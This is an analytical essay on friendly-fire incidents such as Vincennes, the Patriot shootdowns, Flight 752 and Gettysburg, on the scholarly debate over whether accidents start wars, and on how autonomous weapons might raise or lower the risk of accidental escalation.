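- The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed this on as fact. A glance at the console in front of him would have corrected it.
- Rogers was watching the gunboats on the ship's large displays, which could not show altitude as it changed.

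A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone already certain of what is happening rejects conflicting data without realizing it. The investigators also listed the thought of *Stark* among the human factors behind the decision.

Two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted it. He pointed out that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have classified the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and that at nine miles and some 13,000 feet it could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, reading the screens perfectly might not have saved the airliner, and the procedure of treating an unknown aircraft as an enemy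 until it proved otherwise was more at fault.

Rogers's conduct counts somewhat against Crowe's view. His air-defence adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he would expect from an attacker. He was still looking for evidence, and the next evidence he received was false. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate *Sides* nearby under the same rules, wrote in 1989 that he had looked at the same contact and reached the opposite conclusion, that it was no threat.

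The first report the ship sent its superiors contradicted the ship's own tapes, so the mistake passed up the chain of command. John Buche, an American diplomat, recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) seeing Crowe explain the shootdown on television. Crowe's account was wrong on several points. He described an aircraft diving outside its air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing inside it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. If Iran had threatened to retaliate that afternoon, American leaders would have judged the threat using the same misreading that had caused the ship to fire.

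Crist gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight that Iranian boats had started. That argument looked weaker after 1992, when he acknowledged that *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters. He also proposed fixes, such as showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Iran never accepted that the shootdown was a mistake. President Reagan expressed deep regret, and the United States and Iran reached a settlement in 1996.

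### Patriot, 2003: when the computer supplies the label

The computer in Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, classifies each track by speed, height and flight path, whereas Aegis did not identify the kind of aircraft it was tracking. Patriot can classify a track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. Crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles because these leave so little time to respond.

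During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond. They interrogated the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

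In a summary of its inquiry published in 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because the designers had based them on many missiles from around the world. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the modes that might have identified it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew were working largely on their own. They were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

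On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had tried to prevent another accident after the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Nobody decided to shoot, but people had chosen the mode and given the order that allowed the system to fire.

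The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and credited the system with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles, which is an argument for automation. But allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by that much, even a very small rate of false classification is dangerous. The board found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were in. It recommended giving operators more control and noted that exercises had already exposed the poor performance of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The Army had therefore known about one cause of the deaths and left it in place, as Sagan's work would lead us to expect.

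### Flight 752: a crew without an answer

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and put its air defences on alert for a counterattack. It did not close its airspace. A few hours later a mobile air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people on board.

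Iranian civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it properly, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without an answer, less than a minute after he first saw the target. An Iranian general said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

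By Iran's account, the operator was supposed to wait for approval but fired without it when his radio failed, so his superiors had not delegated the decision to him. A rule that requires permission works only if crews know that silence means "no", and an operator who expects a cruise missile has a strong incentive to treat silence as permission. Canadian investigators, who studied the case because many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents, found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown but blamed its authorities for the conditions that allowed it. Other airliners had left the same airport safely that morning, which makes it hard to blame the shootdown entirely on a crowded or confusing sky.

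Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted it, and protests followed in Iranian cities. The United States had not responded to the missile attack with force, so no American strike was on its way when the crew fired.

### *Gettysburg*: two missiles at its own side

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had launched drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night after American air strikes. *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier's group, and its captain believed he was firing at a cruise missile.

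Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's crew thought all the carrier's aircraft had landed and had two returning jets tagged as "unknown". Within about a minute they fired a missile at each. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile reached them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but for almost five minutes the watch officer responsible for breaking off an engagement gave no order to do so. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) confirms that nobody died or suffered a major injury.

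Several safeguards had failed at about the same time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working and that the crew on watch did not know. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out. The crew had reduced their radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and restored it only shortly before they fired. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar. *Gettysburg* had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

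The IFF fault also affected other ships. A Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", so any of their crews could have been missing the same friendly aircraft. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis faults.

Even so, the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. In 1988, investigators had concluded that Rogers "acted in a prudent manner" when the *Vincennes* killed 290 people. They considered the information Rogers had used, while the *Gettysburg* investigators judged the captain by all the information available to him. Rogers would have been judged more harshly by the later standard, because the correct altitude was on consoles a few feet away.

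The later standard is harder on captains, but it gives a navy more reason to ask why good information did not reach them. The investigators also examined failures higher in the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors* says that the report faulted people along the chain of command for relying on technology instead of judgement and for not speaking up. The reliance on technology resembles automation bias, though the crew trusted equipment that had stopped working, a problem that better fault reporting might have prevented.

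### Kuwait, March 2026

Friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake, according to Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, and the Americans thanked it for its help in the war. Iranian state television claimed that Iran had targeted one of the planes.

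The phrase "air defenses" may wrongly suggest a missile battery on the ground. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. If so, a pilot made the mistake in daylight, because the time Ryan gives in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* corresponds to just after seven in the morning in Kuwait. Neither government has published findings that explain why he fired, what his rules were or what his equipment showed him.

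Outlook India's *From Reapers To F-15s* reports that the US Congressional Research Service still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in October. The same list has one F-15E destroyed over Iran, so friendly fire destroyed three times as many of these fighters in the air as the enemy did. The shootdown of the three jets is the war's only confirmed case of an ally's defences shooting down American jets. A tanker aircraft crashed in Iraq ten days after the shootdown, killing six, but Military Times' *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026) notes that Central Command ruled out both hostile and friendly fire.

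### Where the decisive mistake lay

This comparison of causes excludes Kuwait, because the cause there is still unknown, and the first Tonkin Gulf engagement, because the crew identified a real attack.

| Case | What the equipment showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Tonkin Gulf, 4 August | False radar and sonar contacts | Believed them and fired for hours |
| *Stark* | A real aircraft, correctly tracked | Warned it late and did not fire |
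| *Vincennes* | A climbing aircraft | Reported it as descending and fired |
| Patriot and the Tornado | An aircraft, labelled as a missile | Accepted the label and fired |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | A missile that did not exist | Readied the launchers; the system fired |
| Flight 752 | An airliner on the wrong bearing | Had misaligned the unit; fired without approval |
| *Gettysburg* | Friendly jets, not identified as such | Missed other signs and fired |

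Human error was clearly decisive in *Stark*, *Vincennes* and flight 752. Both Patriot cases began with a machine error, but the machine also released the weapon only in the second. *Gettysburg* falls in between, because either working IFF or a crew that had kept better track of its own aircraft would probably have prevented the shot.

Crews' expectations seem to have mattered more than how long they had to decide. The American destroyers had hours on 4 August and *Stark* had minutes, so short decision times do not explain everything. The crews that fired wrongly were expecting an attack, and *Stark*'s crew was not. Once someone had called a contact an F-14 or a missile, the people around him mostly stopped asking what else it might be.

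In most of the false engagements, the crew lacked good information about their own side or neutral traffic, rather than about the enemy. *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017), a study of military disasters for the Australian air force, includes a case with even less automation, in which American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. In the foreword, Charles Vandepeer concludes that critical failures often came from misreading things within the decision-makers' control. This is mildly encouraging, because a navy can correct such failures more easily than it can learn an enemy's intentions. It can check its IFF, tell the cruiser which aircraft are still in the air and put an airline timetable where the crew will see it.

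Taking the decision away from people might not have helped. A computer would not have misread the altitude on *Vincennes*, but if its programmers had given it Crowe's list of warning signs (an unknown aircraft from a military airfield, approaching without answering radio calls during a gunfight), it could still have fired even with every reading correct.

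## Do accidents start wars?

The attack on *Stark* and the shooting down of Iran Air's Airbus and flight 752 killed 503 people, and no war followed. A wider war followed the reported attack in the Tonkin Gulf, which never happened, but American officials had already drawn up a list of targets. If accidents generally end in apologies and settlements, or only give a government an excuse for a war it had already planned, Sagan's subject matters much less than it seems.

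### The sceptics' case

CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), the opening of an article in Foreign Affairs, gives a moderate version of this view. Few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation, and leaders often hold back after an incident because war would not serve their interests, as Kennedy did after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran attacked Israel with many drones and missiles. Neither attack led to a full-scale war at the time.

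By March 2026 the United States was nevertheless at war with Iran. That doesn't refute the article, since nothing suggests that an accident started the war. But the war is a reason not to treat an incident as over too soon, because an incident that doesn't start a war in the month it happens can still leave two governments more ready to fight.

Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, go further and deny that accidental wars happen. They rely on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it difficult to name one that was accidental. They argue that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause, because leaders fight when they expect to gain something they could not get peacefully. People died when an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and when a Chinese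 fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane in 2001, but Pottinger and Turpin see no serious possibility that either incident could have led to war.

They also think the fear of accidents does harm. They suggest that China may fly dangerously close to American aircraft in the hope that the United States will send fewer of them for fear of an accident. This suits their larger argument for deterring China more firmly over Taiwan, but it could still be true.

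The usual counter-example is the First World War. In the traditional account, mobilisation plans dragged governments into a war they did not want. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) recall in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that the historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this account in 1990, having found very little evidence that statesmen had lost control. In his reading, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of negotiation and let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called "an abdication of control". He also objected that the theory of inadvertent war relied to an extraordinary degree on this one crisis. Other scholars dispute his reading of 1914, but Quackenbush (2023) also concludes from modern research that the war began through deliberate choices.

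The two sides are partly answering different questions. Most sceptics ask whether anybody decided to fight. Governments almost always decide something between an incident and a war, so hardly any war counts as accidental by that standard. For someone who writes rules of engagement, it matters more whether the war would have happened without the accident. An accident can cause even a deliberate war. For example, a crew might shoot down an airliner by mistake, and the victims' government, in full control of its forces, might then vote to attack a country that it would otherwise have left alone.

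The argument about pretexts has a similar gap. It assumes that a leader who wants a war and is denied one excuse will soon find another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 20% chance that such a leader dies, loses office or changes his mind. If no incident gives him an excuse for three years, the chance that he is still in office and still wants the war is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Preventing the incidents would then prevent nearly half of these wars, even though all of them would have been intentional.

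### Sagan's examples of accidental war

*Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (Szarejko and Arquilla, 2021) summarises two historical cases that Sagan has offered against the sceptics. He argues that a false warning of French invasion set off the Seven Years' War, and that Japanese army officers invaded Manchuria in 1931 against the wishes of their civilian government.

*The Anglo-French Seven Years' War, 1756-1763*, lecture notes by the political scientist Van Evera, lists several false warnings that colonial governors sent to London before the war. Robert Dinwiddie of Virginia reported that the French had invaded east of the Alleghenies and were preparing a general invasion of British North America. William Shirley of Massachusetts reported an invasion of his own colony. Dinwiddie was also an investor in the Ohio Company, which stood to receive up to 500,000 acres in the valley that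 Britain and France were disputing, and he did not tell London that he was building forts there.

It is much less clear whether the warnings caused the war. By 1753, France had destroyed a British trading post in the Ohio Valley and built two forts there. In May 1754, Virginians under George Washington ambushed a French party and killed ten men, including its commander. The French had come to warn the British to leave, just as Washington had gone to a French fort a few months earlier to warn the French to leave. Early in 1755, Britain sent two battalions, expecting that France would not respond. France sent six, on warships stripped of their guns. The British navy tried to intercept them but caught only two of the eighteen ships. War followed in May 1756.

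The governors' reports probably made London readier to send those two battalions, but the dispute over the valley was real, and men had already died in it. The escalation that followed was mostly inadvertent, because each government deliberately took steps that it wrongly expected the other to tolerate. The false warning was one cause among several, and it came from an official with money at stake rather than from an honest mistake. Van Evera leaves open whether the war was inadvertent, but he asks whether a professional intelligence service with no land to sell might have prevented it.

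The case that an unauthorised act caused the conflict is much stronger for Manchuria. In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a section of railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese and seized the city. The army then took the rest of Manchuria. The government in Tokyo had not authorised the attack, so without the officers there would have been no invasion that month. There might have been one later, since many in the army wanted it. Ministers also accepted the seizure when they could have tried to reverse it.

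Blainey treated Manchuria as a rare modern exception to the rule that governments start wars, but he denied that it was an accident, because the officers knew what they were doing. It is accidental escalation by the definition used here, since the state did not fully control its forces. But better rules of engagement would not have stopped officers who staged their own pretext, so Manchuria is poor evidence about the danger from a crew acting in good faith on a misleading radar picture.

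Szarejko and Arquilla give better examples of accidental war from smaller conflicts. They write that good-faith errors and unauthorised violence started several conflicts between the United States and Native American groups in early American history. Surveys of wars between recognised states tend to leave such conflicts out, which may be one reason accidental wars look so rare.

Even some sceptics allow that accidents can start wars. The Diplomat's *North Korea and the Fallacy of Accidental Wars* (2013) lists conditions that make accidental war more likely, including poor communication and incomplete control of the armed forces, and accepts that a rogue artillery commander or submarine captain can in effect start the fighting.

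### Using the risk of accident as a threat

Thomas Schelling thought leaders could gain from a risk they did not fully control. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would destroy both sides. A leader can make a more believable threat by taking a step that *might* lead to war, such as sending ships to stop other ships, and leaving the opponent to worry about what happens next. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes him defining the tactic as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war".

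Thomas Schelling pictured two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but either can dance about on the loose gravel until the other gives in.

A small calculation shows who gives in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would cost each side 1,000. Backing down would cost one leader 20 and the other 50. Standing firm at a risk of war *p* has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, so one leader should tolerate a risk of up to 2% and the other up to 5%. If the crisis raises the risk to 3%, the leader with less at stake should back down. (This leaves out the hope that the opponent will yield first, which would make both hold on longer.)

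If Schelling is right, a leader has a reason to keep some of the danger that Sagan wants to remove, because it can frighten an opponent into concessions. But it is hard to see where that danger comes from if leaders always decide whether to go to war, as the sceptics claim. A rational leader would not start a nuclear war after an accident, and his opponent would know this and have no reason to concede. Quackenbush points out that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on accidental war, so they would be weakened along with Sagan's argument if such wars did not happen.

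Pauly and McDermott try to keep both the choice and the risk. They agree with the sceptics that an accident leaves leaders with a decision, and that even the accidental use of a nuclear weapon would not start a nuclear war unless somebody responded. The risk, they argue, lies in how people decide. A frightened or humiliated leader may escalate when a calm one would not, and neither side can be sure beforehand how its own leader will behave, let alone the other's. They name three sources of risk:

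- **Accidents.** A missile launches by mistake or two aircraft collide, and leaders have to choose a response.
- **Loss of self-control.** A leader panics, or acts on a false alarm or a misreading of the enemy.
- **Loss of control over others.** Subordinates with predelegated authority, or without any authority, make the choice instead.

Two common errors make the first of these worse. Leaders overestimate their control over events, so they take steps that make an accident more likely. They also tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, so they may mistake a lone officer's error for a decision by its government.

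This account explains how accidents could lead to wars that people still had the power to prevent. But it is a theory with illustrations, and doesn't measure how often anger or panic has decided a crisis. In a critical essay collected by Hymans and colleagues, Joshua Rovner suggests that such threats may neither give leverage nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect was not yet clear.

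The sceptics' argument is weakest where leaders have predelegated authority, because a subordinate may then respond before the leader can choose restraint.

### Three recent incidents that did not escalate

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved air strikes on Iran and then cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. He also said that an Iranian officer had probably made a mistake, and that a crew on board the drone would have made a big difference.

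Sceptics can fairly cite this as restraint, but Trump had already approved the strikes, and the reasons he gave for calling them off would not have applied to every incident. He might have gone ahead if a crew had been killed or the casualty estimate had been lower.

A missile launch on 9 March 2022 was much more clearly an accident. India's air force fired an unarmed cruise missile by mistake, and it came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, even though India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

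One nuclear-armed state landed a missile in another and faced only a protest, which is good evidence for the sceptics. But the circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. There was no crisis, only one missile came, and within minutes Pakistan could see that it had done little damage. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. If Pakistani officers had seen the same missile during that fighting, they would have had no reason to think it was a mistake.

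War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes the third incident. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. The harassment was deliberate, whether or not the pilot meant to hit the drone. Schelling had called one aircraft buzzing another the purest real-life example of the kind of threat he described. The United States protested but did not use force.

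Two of these three incidents destroyed drones, which carry no crew. War on the Rocks suggests that such losses could ease tensions in a crisis because they arouse less emotion than deaths do. If so, the 2019 and 2023 incidents are weak evidence of what a government would do after losing a manned aircraft.

### What thirty near misses can prove

The sceptics' best evidence is the long list of incidents that did not lead to war. How much reassurance a list like that can give is partly a matter of arithmetic. As an illustration, take 30 near misses and no war. If each carried the same risk of war *p*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 30 times. To find the largest risk that the record allows at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

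(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.095

A risk of 9.5% per incident would give a clean record of this length one time in 20. Higher risks would do so even less often, so statisticians would rule them out at this level of confidence. The record is compatible with everything below that:

| Risk of war per incident | Chance of no war in 30 incidents | Chance of at least one war in the next 30 |
|---|---|---|
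| 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 26% |
| 5% | 21% | 79% |
| 9.5% | 5% | 95% |

A risk near zero per incident fits the record best, because it makes it almost certain that there would be no wars. But a risk of 1% fits nearly as well, and would mean a one-in-four chance of war over the next 30 incidents. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take 299 incidents without a war.

The probability that the risk is below 9.5% depends on what one believed beforehand, so the 95% confidence level doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. Someone who began by thinking every risk from 0 to 100% equally plausible should, after 30 incidents without a war, put the chance of at least one war in the next 30 incidents at 30/61, or 49%. Someone persuaded by Blainey's survey would start and end with a much lower estimate. The near misses alone can't establish which starting point is right.

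All of this assumes that the incidents are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The incidents of October 1962 clearly were not, because the same crisis had put forces on alert and led people in many places to expect an attack. If the 30 near misses really came from five crises, there are only five trials, and the upper limit is 45% per crisis. Learning also breaks independence, usually by lowering the risk, as when NORAD changed its test messages after June 1980.

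The calculation also assumes that the incidents are alike. Suppose 29 of them were harmless peacetime mishaps and one carried a 50% risk of war. Half the time, no war would occur, and the average risk would be below 2%. That average would badly mislead a president facing another incident like the dangerous one. The next serious incident may also be unlike any on the list. According to War on the Rocks, accidental escalation has been somewhat rare, but the risk is likely to be higher between the United States and China because missile-armed fleets gain so much by attacking first.

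The list is also biased. People call an incident a near miss only if no war followed, and otherwise they call it a cause of the war. A count of near misses will therefore always show a clean record, however dangerous the incidents were. An unbiased count would include every comparable accident or unauthorised attack, whether or not war followed. Adding Manchuria to the 30 would give one war in 31 incidents and raise the upper limit to about 14%. One could fairly object that a mutiny doesn't belong on the same list as a stray missile, but that objection applies equally to many of the harmless incidents already on the list.

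## How could autonomous weapons make accidental escalation more or less likely?

Many of the near misses since 1960 stayed harmless because somebody held back. An officer at Volk Field telephoned Duluth before the interceptors took off, and Kennedy suspended a reprisal he had agreed to four days earlier. Once a crew has switched on an autonomous weapon, nobody has to decide again before each shot, so this chance to hold back disappears. But people also make mistakes that a machine would not, as when *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that its own screens showed climbing. Scharre (2017) told the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts that handing targeting decisions to machines might make war more precise and humane, or it might lead to more accidents and less human responsibility.

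### Rules of engagement as software

A lawyer drafting rules of engagement can write "hostile intent" and leave the captain to recognise it, but a programmer has to replace the phrase with things a sensor can measure. These might include an aircraft's distance, speed, height and course, and whether it answers the radio, with a limit set for each. For example, a program might fire at any aircraft within 20 miles, below 10,000 feet, heading for the ship and silent after two warnings. A machine-learning system finds its own patterns in examples, so nobody has to specify the 10,000-foot limit, but people still choose the examples and usually label them hostile or harmless.

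These conditions don't measure intent. A lost pilot with a broken radio can meet all four, while an attacker at 10,100 feet doesn't. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, argues that AI cannot understand context or infer an opponent's intent, which becomes a liability in wartime, when armed forces value some flexibility down the chain of command. One of his examples is the missile test at Vandenberg in October 1962, which he blames on officers who followed their procedures without questioning them when new information arrived. Because those officers were human, the example partly counts against his argument.

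During the US Navy's exercise off Libya in 1981, American pilots had authority to shoot at the Libyan fighters but held their fire. A program that fired whenever it had authority would have attacked them. The government could have programmed its fighters to wait for a hostile act, but then the Libyans would have gotten the first shot. With human pilots, it could avoid this choice by issuing permissive rules and relying on the pilots' restraint, which would have to be written into software beforehand.

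A program that assigns a probability to every contact could apply the president's 81% threshold directly, which a captain can't do. This would close one of the gaps that worried Bouchard, but only if the program's probabilities are accurate.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Those probabilities depend on how common attackers were in the data used to build the program. Under the loose rule in the earlier illustration, an alarm is right 91% of the time in war but only 16% of the time in peace. If the developers used wartime data, the program will also report 91% on a peacetime patrol. That passes the president's threshold, so the ship fires. The program is working as designed, and further tests on wartime data would not reveal the error because 91% is correct for war.

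Horowitz and colleagues call automation "brittle" because it can perform very well in known conditions and fail badly outside them. In 2007, for example, a software fault made eight F-22 fighters lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. Machine learning can fail in stranger ways. Johnson cites an example from Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which an algorithm identified a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush as a baby with a baseball bat. Prabhakar argued that such errors are often inexplicable and unlike human ones, so a supervisor who knows when a tired sailor is likely to make a mistake may not know when to distrust the machine.

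An enemy will look for these errors. According to Horowitz and colleagues, attackers can feed a neural network false data that it misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with its training data. They can also hack the weapon. During a limited war between two of its rivals, a third country might take over one side's autonomous weapon and turn it on a new kind of target, hoping to intensify the fighting. The third country would be acting deliberately, but for the weapon's owner this would be accidental escalation through loss of control.

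In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. He had earlier helped write the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. According to Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*, he expected design failures, hacking and outside manipulation to make these weapons uncontrollable in real-world situations, and concluded that people should always stay "in the loop".

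Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2019 study with Scharre and later served as a Pentagon official, has since given the opposing argument more attention. Surveying the debate in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that armed forces want their systems to work, and that a weapon with large safety flaws doesn't. Modern militaries test strictly, and the difficulty of fully validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces. If he is right, militaries will mostly not deploy the least reliable systems.

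Waltz said much the same about nuclear weapons. The Patriot shootdowns showed that Sagan's answer to him also applies here. Horowitz accepts that elaborate safety systems can fail, but denies that inattention is the cause. Deception is a harder problem for his argument, because even an attentive army can't test against a trick the enemy is saving for the war.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Johnson contrasts the scattered errors of individual people with those of copies of one program, which can all fail together. The average number of mistakes doesn't reflect this danger.

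Imagine a fleet of 1,000 drones, each of which meets one harmless contact per round. In the first case, the drones make mistakes independently, and each wrongly attacks once in 1,000 encounters on average. In the second, all the drones share the same flaw, and a rare condition triggers it in all of them together once in 1,000 rounds on average.

| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
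| Average wrong attacks per round | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds with no wrong attack | 37% | 99.9% |
| Rounds with more than ten wrong attacks | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that 100 test rounds reveal nothing | practically zero | 90% |

The second fleet, with the shared flaw, looks far better until something triggers that flaw. In a hundred rounds of testing, the first fleet would make about 100 wrong attacks, and its owner would return it to the manufacturer. The second fleet would pass the same test nine times out of ten.

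The two fleets also look different to an opponent. A government can explain one mistaken attack as a malfunction, pay compensation and hope to be believed. If 1,000 drones attack at the same moment, the other side will see a coordinated offensive, because until now only an order could make so many weapons attack at once.

A navy could divide the 1,000 drones into ten groups, each with different software. A single flaw would then affect at most 100 drones, but some group would fail about once in 100 rounds instead of once in 1,000, so the average number of drones failing per round would stay the same. Smaller, more frequent failures are probably preferable if the main fear is war, although ten programs cost more to write and test than one.

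The difference between people and software is also smaller than Johnson suggests, because crews who share training, warnings and equipment can share mistakes. The fault in the identification equipment on *Gettysburg* affected other ships too. One correction can repair every copy of a program, whereas a commander can't remove a false expectation from fifty crews overnight. But somebody has to find the software flaw first, and they may not notice it until it causes the mass attack.

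### When each side's weapons answer the other's

Besides failures in one side's weapons, Horowitz and colleagues worry that opposing systems could interact in unexpected ways, because neither side can test its weapons against the other's real software.

A simple model shows how a single false shot might spread. Suppose, as an illustration, that every shot by either side draws on average *m* further shots from the other. The first shot draws *m* replies, those draw *m*² more, and so on, so when *m* is below 1 the total is:

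1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.5, one false shot leads to a total of two shots. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.95 it is twenty. Above 1 the formula sets no limit, and the exchange can grow until the weapons run out, the forces lose contact or somebody stops it. Two navies that each make their weapons slightly quicker to return fire could therefore turn a skirmish into something much larger without noticing a big change in their own rules.

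Two navies may see only harmless incidents at first, even if their automated systems could escalate out of control, because the number of replies to each shot varies and some shots draw none. If the replies vary at random in the simplest way (a Poisson distribution) and average 1.1 per shot (*m* = 1.1), about 82% of exchanges still die out by themselves. The chance of five harmless incidents in a row would be 38%, and both navies might then reasonably think that their systems were stable.

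Speed matters most when *m* is above 1. If *m* is 1.1 and people approve every reply, a round of fire might take five minutes. After an hour, the latest round would contain about three shots on average, and two presidents would have had time to talk. If machines complete a round every second, the latest round would contain about 300 shots after one minute. This is an extreme form of what Perrow calls tight coupling. When *m* is below 1, faster weapons mostly mean that the same small number of shots is fired sooner, although they also remove any chance for people to stop the exchange early.

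Nobody has measured *m* for real weapons, and it wouldn't stay constant, because ships run out of missiles, drones fly out of range, and a government could require its weapons to seek permission after a fixed number of shots. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A wargame can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is between real governments.

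### The stock-market analogy

The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Johnson cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's finding that automated trading enabled and amplified the fall. Trading programs reacted to prices that other programs had just moved, much as one side's weapons might react to the other's. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes pessimists' fear of similar "flash wars".

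Johnson himself limits the comparison because markets have authorities that can intervene. During the flash crash, a futures exchange in Chicago stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A flash war would be worse in these respects, because no authority above states can impose a pause on two navies and nobody can undo a missile strike on a ship.

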